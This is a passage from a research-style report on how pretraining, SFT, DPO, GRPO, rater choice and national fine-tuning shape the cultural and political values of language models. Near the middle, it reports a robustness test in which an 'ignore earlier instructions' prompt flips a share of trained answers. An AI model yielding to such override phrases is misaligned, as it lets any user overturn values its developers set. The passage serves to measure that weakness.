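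The opposing view, which underlies LeCun's plan, is that a broad base model already contains many outlooks and later training selects among them. This extends the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Represented but misread* (2026) describes as the idea that models gain knowledge in pretraining and mainly learn formats afterwards. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) makes the related claim that safety training suppresses cultural knowledge a model already has.

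| Test | If the foreign base leaves a lasting structure | If later training selects an outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a base with the assistant built from it | The base already has the lean | The lean appears after post-training |
| Give different bases the same post-training | Their values stay different | Their values become similar |
| Train a localised model further for other purposes | The foreign default returns | The local values last |
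| Ask about topics outside the local training | Answers follow the foreign default | Answers follow local values |

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with the assistants trained from them. The models were given disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model was close to neutral on China, but its assistant favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, though the sizes of the shifts make chance a less likely explanation.

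This favours selection, at least on geopolitics, but some of the bases are less neutral than that label suggests. One of the six that Bladon and Bent call near-neutral had odds of about two to one against China, and the seventh base had odds of more than four to one against. They also accept that a base may have a lean that a forced choice doesn't reveal. The American lean of Chinese assistants on private morality remains unexplained, because their developers haven't published the corpora.

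Tests that give different base models the same later training provide some evidence for a lasting structure. In the Llama 2 experiment, differences in Chinese text survived the same English post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. Those built on Llama leaned towards agency (individual achievement and control), while those built on Gemma leaned towards communion (ties with others). This is close to the difference that matters to the daughter. However, the controlled runs started from versions that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so that earlier post-training could be the source of the difference.

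How long an added value lasts seems to depend on when developers add it and what training follows. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic text about compassion for animals. Later training on helpful answers weakened this value, while training on code preserved it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) moved some music text from post-training into pretraining, keeping the total amount fixed. The model was worse at predicting music text at first, but lost less of this ability after fine-tuning on chemistry. If values behave the same way, local material will have a longer-lasting effect when developers include it from the start, which would be an advantage of a regional base model over a shared one fine-tuned later.

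The fourth prediction has had only indirect tests. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to give base models the opinions of American social groups. The resulting lean also appeared, more weakly, on survey questions outside the training set. A second round of SFT could remove such a lean, but since an earlier round had created it, this is little evidence about leans that come from pretraining.

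Selection also requires the base model to distinguish between the outlooks. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had a small Gemma assistant write 270 academic introductions as British or Chinese researchers. A simple classifier could identify the assigned nationality from the model's hidden states with 96.8% accuracy, although the full texts did not differ significantly between the two nationalities. This suggests that a model can encode distinctions that don't appear in its output. But the prompts named the nationality, so the classifier may have partly detected that label rather than a cultural outlook.

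For now, the evidence doesn't justify a separate base model for every country. Training on a few thousand documents was enough to change how Llama 2 described China, which suggests that developers can alter at least some of a foreign base model's leanings without pretraining a new one. But further training may weaken these changes, so developers should test local values again after the last round, especially if that round aims to make the model more helpful.

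One could test directly whether regions need their own base models by pretraining otherwise identical models on different regional corpora, then giving them the same post-training. Minder, Jiao and colleagues use a similar design for safety in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They pretrain models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with or without added moral reflections, and give both kinds the same SFT. A regional version could compare a mainly Arabic base with a mainly English one, testing both in a language they handle equally well. If the two still gave the daughter different advice after extensive fine-tuning on the same Egyptian examples, the case for an Arabic base would be much stronger.

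## How do the stages of post-training set and change values?

A country that adopts a foreign base model can still choose how to post-train it. Experiments on small open models suggest that supervised fine-tuning has the largest effect on the values a model expresses. Preference optimisation on the usual data changes them less, but it can change them a lot if the paired answers express different values. The order of the stages also affects how much of a model's earlier leaning remains, which matters to anyone adding national values to a regional model.

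### From base model to assistant

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues argued that standard post-training might reduce distributional pluralism, the degree to which a model's answers match the spread of views in a population. They reported early evidence from their own experiments and other work. They pointed out that methods such as RLHF fit a model to the average preference and treat disagreement between people as noise. For example, when asked who should care for an ageing parent, 60% of a population might say "take her in", while 30% and 10% give two other answers. If "take her in" earns the highest average rating, the model scores best by giving that answer every time, and its answers no longer reflect the views of the other 40%.

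Later evidence also shows narrowing. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident false answers, tracked openly documented model families through training and found that the models' probabilities became more concentrated at each stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. The study is about factual errors, so it doesn't show which opinions a model loses.

Political tests suggest that post-training also pushes models to the left. Czolgowski and Iyasele's *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Rozado, which found that most assistants leaned left on these tests, while base models were comparatively neutral. This resembles Bladon and Bent's finding that most models favoured their developer's side in international disputes only after post-training.

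But a base model may score as neutral only because it can't answer multiple-choice questions properly. Liu and colleagues gave three base models multiple-choice opinion questions and recorded which option number had the highest probability. In every set of questions, each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the team didn't treat these answers as evidence of the models' values. If the first option is left-wing on half of a test's questions and right-wing on the other half, a model that always picks it will score in the centre.

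### What the example answers teach

Free-text answers avoid the problem of option numbers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used them to follow models' values during training instead of testing only the finished models. They started from 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries and chose 11 topics on which people disagree, including abortion, immigration and family. After removing factual questions, they sampled 50 prompts per topic, 550 in all. In one, a person asks whether "we" should "close the gates and stop immigration".

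At regular points in training, the model answered each prompt five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and found 92% agreement with these judgements. Averaging over a topic's prompts gives *v*<sub>s</sub>, the model's probability of taking stance *s*. The team used two measures of change:

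drift magnitude = *v*<sub>s</sub>(end of stage) − *v*<sub>s</sub>(start of stage)

drift time = steps until *v*<sub>s</sub> comes close to its highest or lowest level / all steps in the stage

If neutral answers rise from 40% to 78%, the drift magnitude is 0.38. If nearly all of that rise happens in the first 540 of 6,000 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model wrote. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-weight Llama model's neutral answers by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09 and the team saved the model only every 500 steps, so most of the change had happened by about the first checkpoint. Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive answers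 by 0.15.

These changes follow the content of the datasets. Of the WildChat examples related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals rather than balanced answers, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the chatbot's replies. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach values. A national developer who starts from a ready-made instruction dataset may therefore also import the way another company's model answers questions about immigration or abortion.

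### Why preference data often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF, and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, but this understates the change on some topics. On UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.02 with DPO, 0.11 with PPO and 0.18 with SimPO. Support for climate action rose by 0.27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

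The effect is still usually modest, probably because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs express similar values and differ mainly in style, such as length or tone. If an annotator sees two replies to the daughter that both recommend a care home and chooses the clearer one, the model learns to write clearly but learns nothing about whether her mother should move in with her.

To test this explanation, the team made pairs of answers that did disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the training data marked the supporting answer as better, and the other marked the opposing one. The table shows the results on immigration for the small Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat.

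| Method | Rise in support when supportive answers were preferred | Rise in opposition when opposing answers were preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |

DPO now had a large effect in both directions. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it strengthens views the model already holds and only partly instills views that conflict with them. This fits the results on immigration but not those on abortion, where the probability of an opposing answer rose by 0.90 when opposing answers were preferred, and so must have ended at 0.90 or higher.

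PPO changed values little because it penalizes movement away from the fine-tuned model, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. However, in the published results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. Those results are hard to use because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model, which is probably an error. Still, it isn't safe for a developer to assume that PPO always preserves values.

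### When the examples disagree

National training data will contain opposing opinions, since people in every country disagree. Liu and colleagues tested what models learn from such mixtures. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with and without a college degree, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

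For each pair, the team made eleven training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and SFT then both, in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question (eight here), and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

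Let *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> be the numbers of questions on which a trained model gives the first and second group's most common answer. Its agreement with the first group is

agreement = *n*<sub>1</sub> / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>)

If *p* is the first group's share of the training examples, then

amplification = agreement − *p* when *p* is above 0.5

amplification = *p* − agreement when *p* is below 0.5

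Suppose 70% of the examples give the Democrats' answer, and the trained model matches Democrats on 84 of 100 questions, Republicans on 14 and neither on two. Its agreement is 84/98, or 86%, and its amplification is 86 − 70 = 16 percentage points.

The next table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, for questions that the training covered in different words. A model that always gave the majority's answer would average 25 points. Confidence is 0 if a model divides its probability evenly between the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one. The last column comes from a separate test of whether a new final stage could remove an existing political lean.

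| Training path | Average amplification, in points | Confidence after training on a 50:50 mixture | Existing leans that no final mixture could even out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | below 0.25 | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | about 0.7 | at most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | about 0.5 | at most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | above 0.9 | 17 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | almost 0.8 | 10 of 33 |

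Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. A model that learned a 70:30 mixture perfectly would give the majority's answer a probability of 70% on every question. Agreement counts only the most likely answer, so this model would score 1 and appear to amplify the imbalance by 30 points. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. Amplification was lower, especially for SFT, but didn't disappear.

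That check doesn't fully solve the problem, because it measures distance from the groups' survey answers and not from the training mixture. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose an option, a model that gives it exactly 70% still scores 1. The confidence figures are better evidence that training narrows opinion. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 means one option has about 79% of the probability, and 0.7 means about 95%.

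After DPO on evenly divided data, a model usually sides firmly with Democrats on some questions and with Republicans on others. Its agreement of about 0.5 could make it look balanced overall, even if it gives the daughter only one view of her duty.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering amplified the imbalance much less. Their rate of agreement stayed close to the proportion in the training mixture, although they were almost certain of each answer by the time they gave it. Many current assistants reason this way, so developers should test them with reasoning switched on.

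### Replacing an earlier preference

National fine-tuning may have to reverse something a model learned from regional fine-tuning. To study such reversals, Liu and colleagues used SFT on different mixtures of Republican and Democratic examples to create eleven versions of each model, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. They then trained each version again on every mixture. After a second round of SFT, all versions agreed equally with both parties when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models' views little, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach equal agreement.

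The two methods behave differently because they minimise different things. SFT reaches its minimum when the model gives each answer as often as the examples do, wherever the model started. DPO measures every change from a frozen copy of the starting model. If a share *p* of the pairs prefer answer A to answer B, its minimum is at

odds after = odds before × (*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>1/β</sup>

The odds are the probability of A divided by that of B, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, so the exponent is 10.

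Suppose a regional layer has made a model 99 times as likely to say "take her in" as "look for professional care". In the new national data, 60% of the examples favour professional care.

- Fully trained SFT would make the model recommend professional care 60% of the time.
- Fully trained DPO would divide the old odds by (0.6/0.4)<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. The model would still prefer taking the mother in, by 1.7 to 1.
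- If the national data were evenly split, DPO would multiply the odds by 1 and leave the regional preference unchanged.

The same formula explains how DPO can exaggerate a new preference. If a model starts from even odds, training on a 60:40 majority would end in a preference of 58 to 1. Real training stops well before these end points, but the measured results have the same pattern.

### The order of DPO and GRPO

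GRPO learns only from differences between the answers it samples. If a model gives one of two answers 1% of the time, all eight samples will be the same about 92% of the time, leaving almost no differences to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why the order of DPO and GRPO matters. DPO makes the model confident, so a later GRPO stage samples few varied answers. DPO doesn't need varied samples because its pairs already contain both answers, so it can still have a strong effect after GRPO.

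The path that ends with DPO and then GRPO has low amplification because its final stage has little effect on the model in either direction. That stage adds little new imbalance, but it also fails to remove an old one. In 17 of 33 cases, no final mixture could bring the model to equal agreement. Results for GRPO followed by DPO depended heavily on the model, with failures for seven of the eleven Qwen versions, three of the Llama versions and none of the OLMo versions.

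Two models with the same final lean can also differ in how easily a prompt reverses it. A further test with Llama measured the flip rate, the share of answers matching the model's preferred group that change to the other group's answer under pressure. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give the other answer flipped 39% of these answers in two-stage models that had started neutral and become Democratic. It flipped 14% in models that had leaned Democratic from the start and 2% in those that had changed from Republican to Democratic.

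Those converted models resisted prompts, but changes to their weights often flipped their answers. Halving the weight change from the final stage flipped 59% of their answers, compared with 1% for models that had been Democratic throughout. After three stages of training, fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples flipped 83% of the converted models' answers and 28% of the others'. A prompt test alone could make a newly added value look far more secure than it is. This would matter if a developer later weakened an adapter by merging it with others.

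### Values in ordinary exercises

Developers often use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether values pass to the smaller model even when the exercises contain no opinion questions. They took pairs of Llama models with opposite leans and had each answer 5,000 questions on common sense, exam subjects or school mathematics. They then fine-tuned three smaller models, the students, on these answers, and compared students whose teachers had opposite leans:

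preference gap = agreement of student 1 − agreement of student 2

Student 1 learned from the teacher that leaned towards the first group, and student 2 learned from the other teacher. The gap was positive for every training path, pair of groups, type of exercise and student model. It was largest when the teachers were trained with SFT and GRPO, and smallest when they were trained with SFT and DPO. Transfer also occurred with worked solutions to mathematics problems, so a shared multiple-choice format can't explain all of the transfer.

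The teachers were deliberately trained to have strong leanings, and a commercial model's leanings may be weaker. But regional developers often get training text from a larger foreign model, as the NileChat team did with Command R+. Removing opinion questions from this text may not remove the larger model's values. A developer can check by testing the student's values before and after distillation.

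### Putting a national layer on a regional one

None of these experiments trained a national layer over a regional one, so any conclusions about national layers are inferences. The mixture study also compared American demographic groups, not countries, and scored only multiple-choice answers from models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

SFT seems better when a country wants to replace a regional answer, and DPO when it wants to adjust the answer but keep much of what the region shares. The regional developer should avoid training any strong preference on questions that divide neighbouring countries, especially if regional post-training ends with DPO, because a national GRPO stage might then have little effect. A country that adopts a finished assistant faces a similar difficulty, since the assistant may already have been through several stages of post-training.

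A national team that uses preference optimisation also needs pairs of answers that differ in values. Training only on ratings of helpfulness may make the model more polite without changing which values it prioritises. The team must separately decide whose ratings to collect.

Training can amplify a majority view even when the examples represent the country fairly. If 60% of them tell the daughter to take her mother in, the finished model may recommend this nearly every time. Mixing in general training tasks didn't prevent amplification in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The national team should therefore compare the model's distribution of answers with the public's on each question after the final stage, because an average across questions can hide imbalances in individual answers.

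## Does it matter who gives the feedback?

A national team that collects its own preference data must decide who will compare the answers. People in different countries prefer different answers to some questions, but in the experiments so far, which answers raters see and how developers combine their ratings have mattered at least as much as who the raters are.

### How one reward can serve one group

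In RLHF, the reward model gives every answer a score *r*. Developers usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>)

Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. If a share *p* of raters chose A over B, the best fit is *r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). DPO has no separate reward model, but it uses the same formula. The formula is the same whoever the raters are.

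Suppose raters from two countries compare two answers to the daughter whose mother can no longer live alone. Answer A is "bring her home" and answer B is "look for professional care". In the first country 90% of raters prefer A, and in the second 20% do.

| Ratings used | Share preferring A | *r*(A) − *r*(B) | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country only | 90% | 2.20 | Bring her home |
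| Second country only | 20% | −1.39 | Professional care |
| Pooled, 60% from the first country | 62% | 0.49 | Bring her home |
| Pooled, half from each country | 55% | 0.20 | Bring her home |

A model that always gives the answer with the higher pooled reward satisfies 90% of raters in the first country and 20% in the second. With a separate reward for each country, the figures would be 90% and 80%. Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each country doesn't help, because people in the first country agree with one another more. Their preferred answer gets the higher pooled reward whenever they supply more than 43% of the ratings.

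Separate rewards are possible only if the dataset records who made each choice. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but doesn't link choices to individuals. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work showing that a single reward model favours majority preferences and, in extreme cases, ignores minority ones.

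### PRISM: feedback from 75 countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to record who was giving feedback. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote their own opening messages, including some about their values and some on controversial subjects. They rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

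The national samples are small. All participants used English, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer dataset, points out that over 40% of them were from the United States or Britain. That leaves fewer than 900 people across the other countries, an average of about a dozen each.

The models' rankings varied by region. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. But rankings also changed with the topic, and random samples of 100 people produced noisy results, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. Disagreement also persisted between individuals who asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

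Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They let 100 people pick the model they rated highest on average, then checked how the wider population had rated it. In the American sample, 100 white raters seemed to choose a better model for the whole population than 100 representative raters did, but a worse one for non-white people. As in the two-country example, a good overall average can hide a loss for the smaller group. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others.

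### Raters can choose only from the answers they see

Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others a secular one. If a model produces four secular replies for raters to compare, they can't express a preference for a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this limits most existing preference data.

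They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between a standard Llama reply and three prepared ones for each of 20 everyday requests. Two of the prepared replies took opposite sides on a value, and the third was balanced. Most of the requests concerned the two dimensions of the cultural map. In every country, people's preferences were centred near the balanced reply, but a substantial number fell in each quarter of the map.

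The English replies of 21 models were almost all on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. This comparison may overstate the gap, because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the standard Llama reply. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models became more traditional in Hindi.

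Sampling a model repeatedly rarely produces the missing values. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. When Zhang and colleagues asked for all four replies at once, with an instruction that they should "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

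To test how candidate replies affect training, Zhang and colleagues reused PRISM's opening messages and changed only the replies. The rater, GPT-4o, always chose the reply closer to a given value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO, and measured how often the trained model's replies expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. With ordinary candidates, including PRISM's own from 21 models, the result was close to chance. With deliberately varied candidates, the trained models' replies expressed the value more strongly in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the training replies and scored the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But it applied the same criteria in every condition, so the difference must come from the candidates.

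The team used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. A model still wrote the candidates, so raters can't choose a local option that the model left out. For the daughter's question, a national team could ask local writers to add missing arrangements, such as siblings taking turns.

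### How far do raters from different countries disagree?

Researchers can easily tell people from some countries apart by their survey answers if they use enough questions. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents to the combined World and European Values Surveys from each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple classifier identified a person's country from their answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Small differences on many questions can add up to this accuracy, so two raters from different countries won't necessarily disagree about any particular answer.

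Raters from more similar countries may hardly differ. Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They found no significant difference between the countries on any of the five. The table converts some of their odds ratios into probabilities, assuming that the comparison group has a 50% chance of giving a rating above a given level.

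| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans with Americans (largest country gap) | Helpfulness | 0.86, not significant | 46% |
| Men with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black with white participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |

The paper describes the second result as men rating replies 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a reduction in odds. These differences are moderate, and the largest gap between countries isn't much smaller than the gap between men and women. The study therefore can't rule out a national difference, even between two wealthy Western countries. People who rated the same reply disagreed in about 85% of cases.

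### Changing the raters and combining their ratings

Ali and colleagues next used DPO to train seven models separately on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

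GPT-4o-mini produced these scores, and its ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to those the white and liberal participants would give. The scores therefore don't show that one group gives better feedback. In a fairer test, members of each group would judge the model trained on their own group's ratings.

The way disagreement was handled had a larger effect. The next table shows how much toxicity changed, compared with an untrained model, under five ways of handling several people's ratings of the same reply.

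| Treatment | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Using a finer scale also helped. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, compared with 0.198 when the team converted the same ratings to yes or no and dropped the neutral ones.

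Some of this may come from the amount of data, since requiring raters to agree discards most of the replies. But averaging and using one rater both leave a single rating per reply, and averaging worked much better, so the ratings that a majority vote discards seem to contain useful information. However, the improvement was in toxicity, which doesn't show that the trained model keeps a minority's values. A team that keeps every rating but fits one reward to them would still have the problem in the two-country example.

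### Knowing a custom and sharing a value

Raters' local background matters most clearly when a question has an answer that local people know. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture, mainly Chinese, Arab and Japanese. One is whether it is bad to give a red envelope containing 40 yuan, since the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". Native speakers rated answers from nine models for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 10. The team then used DPO to train four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to prefer the highest-rated answers to the lowest-rated ones.

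GPT-4o scored the models' new answers against human-written ones, with 30 test questions per category and culture. Averaging the published results over the four models and three cultures gives these scores out of 10.

| Category | What the questions ask about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Everyday facts that locals take for granted | 4.47 | 5.05 |
| Opinion | Interpretations of something in the culture | 5.24 | 5.75 |
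| Social norms | How people behave towards one another | 4.58 | 4.95 |
| Entities | Particular foods, places and other items | 3.71 | 4.00 |
| Literacy | Language, proverbs and slang | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Gains were smallest for proverbs and particular items, which suggests that a few thousand preferences don't teach a model many new facts. Gains also varied by model. Llama's average on Chinese culture rose from 3.78 to 4.88, while Mistral's rose only from 3.53 to 3.61. Guo and colleagues found that their data improved cultural awareness more than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large did. But the datasets differed in their questions as well as their raters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of native raters. To measure that benefit, outsiders would have to rate the same answers.

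None of the five categories measures how a model weighs competing values. Even "opinion" means an interpretation of something in the culture, and answers score higher the more closely they match a reference answer.

The high agreement between CARE's native raters also suggests that it mostly measures shared knowledge. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was between 0.84 and 0.92 for CARE's raters, but only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings within the groups that Ali and colleagues studied. The tasks and answers differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a handful of local people may be enough to judge whether an answer about red envelopes is right, while a question about family duty needs many more.

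### Is nationality the right thing to recruit for?

The low agreement within groups supports the objection that individuals matter more than countries. A team that hires ten people from one university as its national raters may learn more about those ten people than about the country. Recruiting across age, religion and income would help, but the team must also keep the individual ratings.

Written guidelines may also matter more than nationality. PRISM gave participants no standard, Ali and colleagues defined each quality, and CARE asked about cultural appropriateness. Agarwal and colleagues, evaluating their own models, asked which reply was more typical of values commonly held in a country. An Indian rater who would choose professional care for her own mother might still mark "bring her home" as more typical. None of these projects gave the same raters two sets of guidelines, so their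 results can't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of nationality.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that even the same ratings can produce different rewards depending on whether the base model is Llama or Gemma. Guo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan and co-authors as evidence that models still favour Western answers after preference optimisation.

Choosing raters by country has had mixed results in training. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment and compared its decisions with published scores for national culture. The model moved moderately closer to India but no closer to Brazil, even though Brazil had more training data. One likely reason is that raters often choose between everyday replies based on style. The published scores also come from surveys of middle managers, whose values may differ from those of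 Brazilian annotators.

The training method can also remove differences that the data contain. When Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for five countries on preferences derived from values surveys, DPO preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries, while SFT preserved 30%. A language model wrote the preference pairs, but a classifier could still identify a respondent's country from them 78% of the time, so the pairs still contained much of the national information.

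Researchers could measure the effect of nationality itself by having many people in several countries rate the same varied answers under the same guidelines, then training one model on each country's ratings, all from the same base. People in each country could then judge all the models without knowing which was theirs. If Egyptians and Brazilians each preferred their own country's model for advice on questions like the daughter's, recruiting raters by country would be worth the expense.

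## Can fine-tuning on a country's data reproduce its values?

Once a national team has decided whose views to collect, it must turn them into training examples. Developers have used survey answers, synthetic questions, role-played conversations, narratives about local life, and answers that local people wrote or approved. Fine-tuning on such data usually brings a model's survey answers somewhat closer to the country's than prompting does. There is less evidence that it improves the model's advice. A model's average score can also improve while its answers stop reflecting the disagreement that exists in every country.

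### What each kind of data teaches

Survey answers are the easiest data to get, because they already exist. Czolgowski and Iyasele used them to correct a model's answers for the groups it represented worst. They asked three models to answer as 63 kinds of people in China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education, and to rate how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. They then measured how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the model's answers into those of the real group, as a share of the largest possible distance. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, answered 5 about 90% of the time when playing an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. In the real group, 37% chose 10. The distance between the model's answers and the real group's was 0.365.

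The researchers took the five groups with the largest reliable errors and trained a LoRA adapter on those groups' answers to other WVS questions. Training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. It reduced Bielik's error by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But Bielik's five worst groups were now all elderly Chinese, whereas before training they had all been American. The average answer to the God question is 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China, so the adapter may simply have made the model answer more religiously whichever group it was playing.

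Synthetic questions extend a survey to more topics. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced CultureSPA, a method in which a model answers generated questions twice, once with a culture named in the prompt and once without. The model is then fine-tuned on the questions where the two answers differ. Its alignment score was 62.3 without cultural prompting, 66.2 with it and 68.0 after fine-tuning, so prompting alone achieved about two-thirds of the total gain. Because the training answers come from the model itself, they can make it use the information it already has about a country more readily, but they can't correct errors in that information.

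Fine-tuning on role-played conversations has the same weakness. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) introduced CLCA, in which models act out social situations adapted to a culture and developers fine-tune on the resulting dialogue. This improved agreement with WVS answers for several kinds of model. The dialogue can teach norms that nobody states outright, such as how a daughter softens a refusal to her mother. But because a model writes both parts, any stereotypes it reproduces about such families end up in the training data.

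*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on World Values Survey answers alone could make models for different cultures more alike and interfere with their factual knowledge. Adding material from human sources, namely Wikipedia text about each culture and short scenarios about local etiquette, made the models more distinct, but its effect on other tasks varied.

Agarwal and colleagues built the PLURAL dataset by turning survey answers into advice on everyday dilemmas. They kept 41 groups of survey questions about how people ought to live and dropped questions about facts or personal habits. For each of 100 respondents per country, language models wrote five dilemmas per group, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's answers and one that opposed them. The team then used DPO to train a separate Llama 3.1 adapter for each of five countries, using 17,400 to 18,900 pairs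 of replies per country. They tested the adapters on 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers. Another model scored the adapters' replies on nine cultural dimensions, and the team compared the averages with each country's published scores.

The next table compares the gains from fine-tuning with those from prompting. The studies in the first two rows prompted the model to play a person from the country both before and after training, so any improvement is a gain over cultural prompting alone.

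| Training data | Test | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers from five groups (Czolgowski and Iyasele) | One survey question left out of training | Starting point | Error 16.8% lower (Bielik) |
| Survey answers from 14 countries (*Aligned but Flattened*) | Survey answers from other respondents | Starting point | 1.7 to 11.9 points higher out of 100 |
| A model's own answers for named cultures (CultureSPA) | Survey questions | 66.2 | 68.0 |
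| Dilemmas based on survey answers (Agarwal and colleagues) | 900 open-ended dilemmas | Error 1.4% to 6.3% lower than with no country named | Error 15.7% to 27.7% lower than with no country named |

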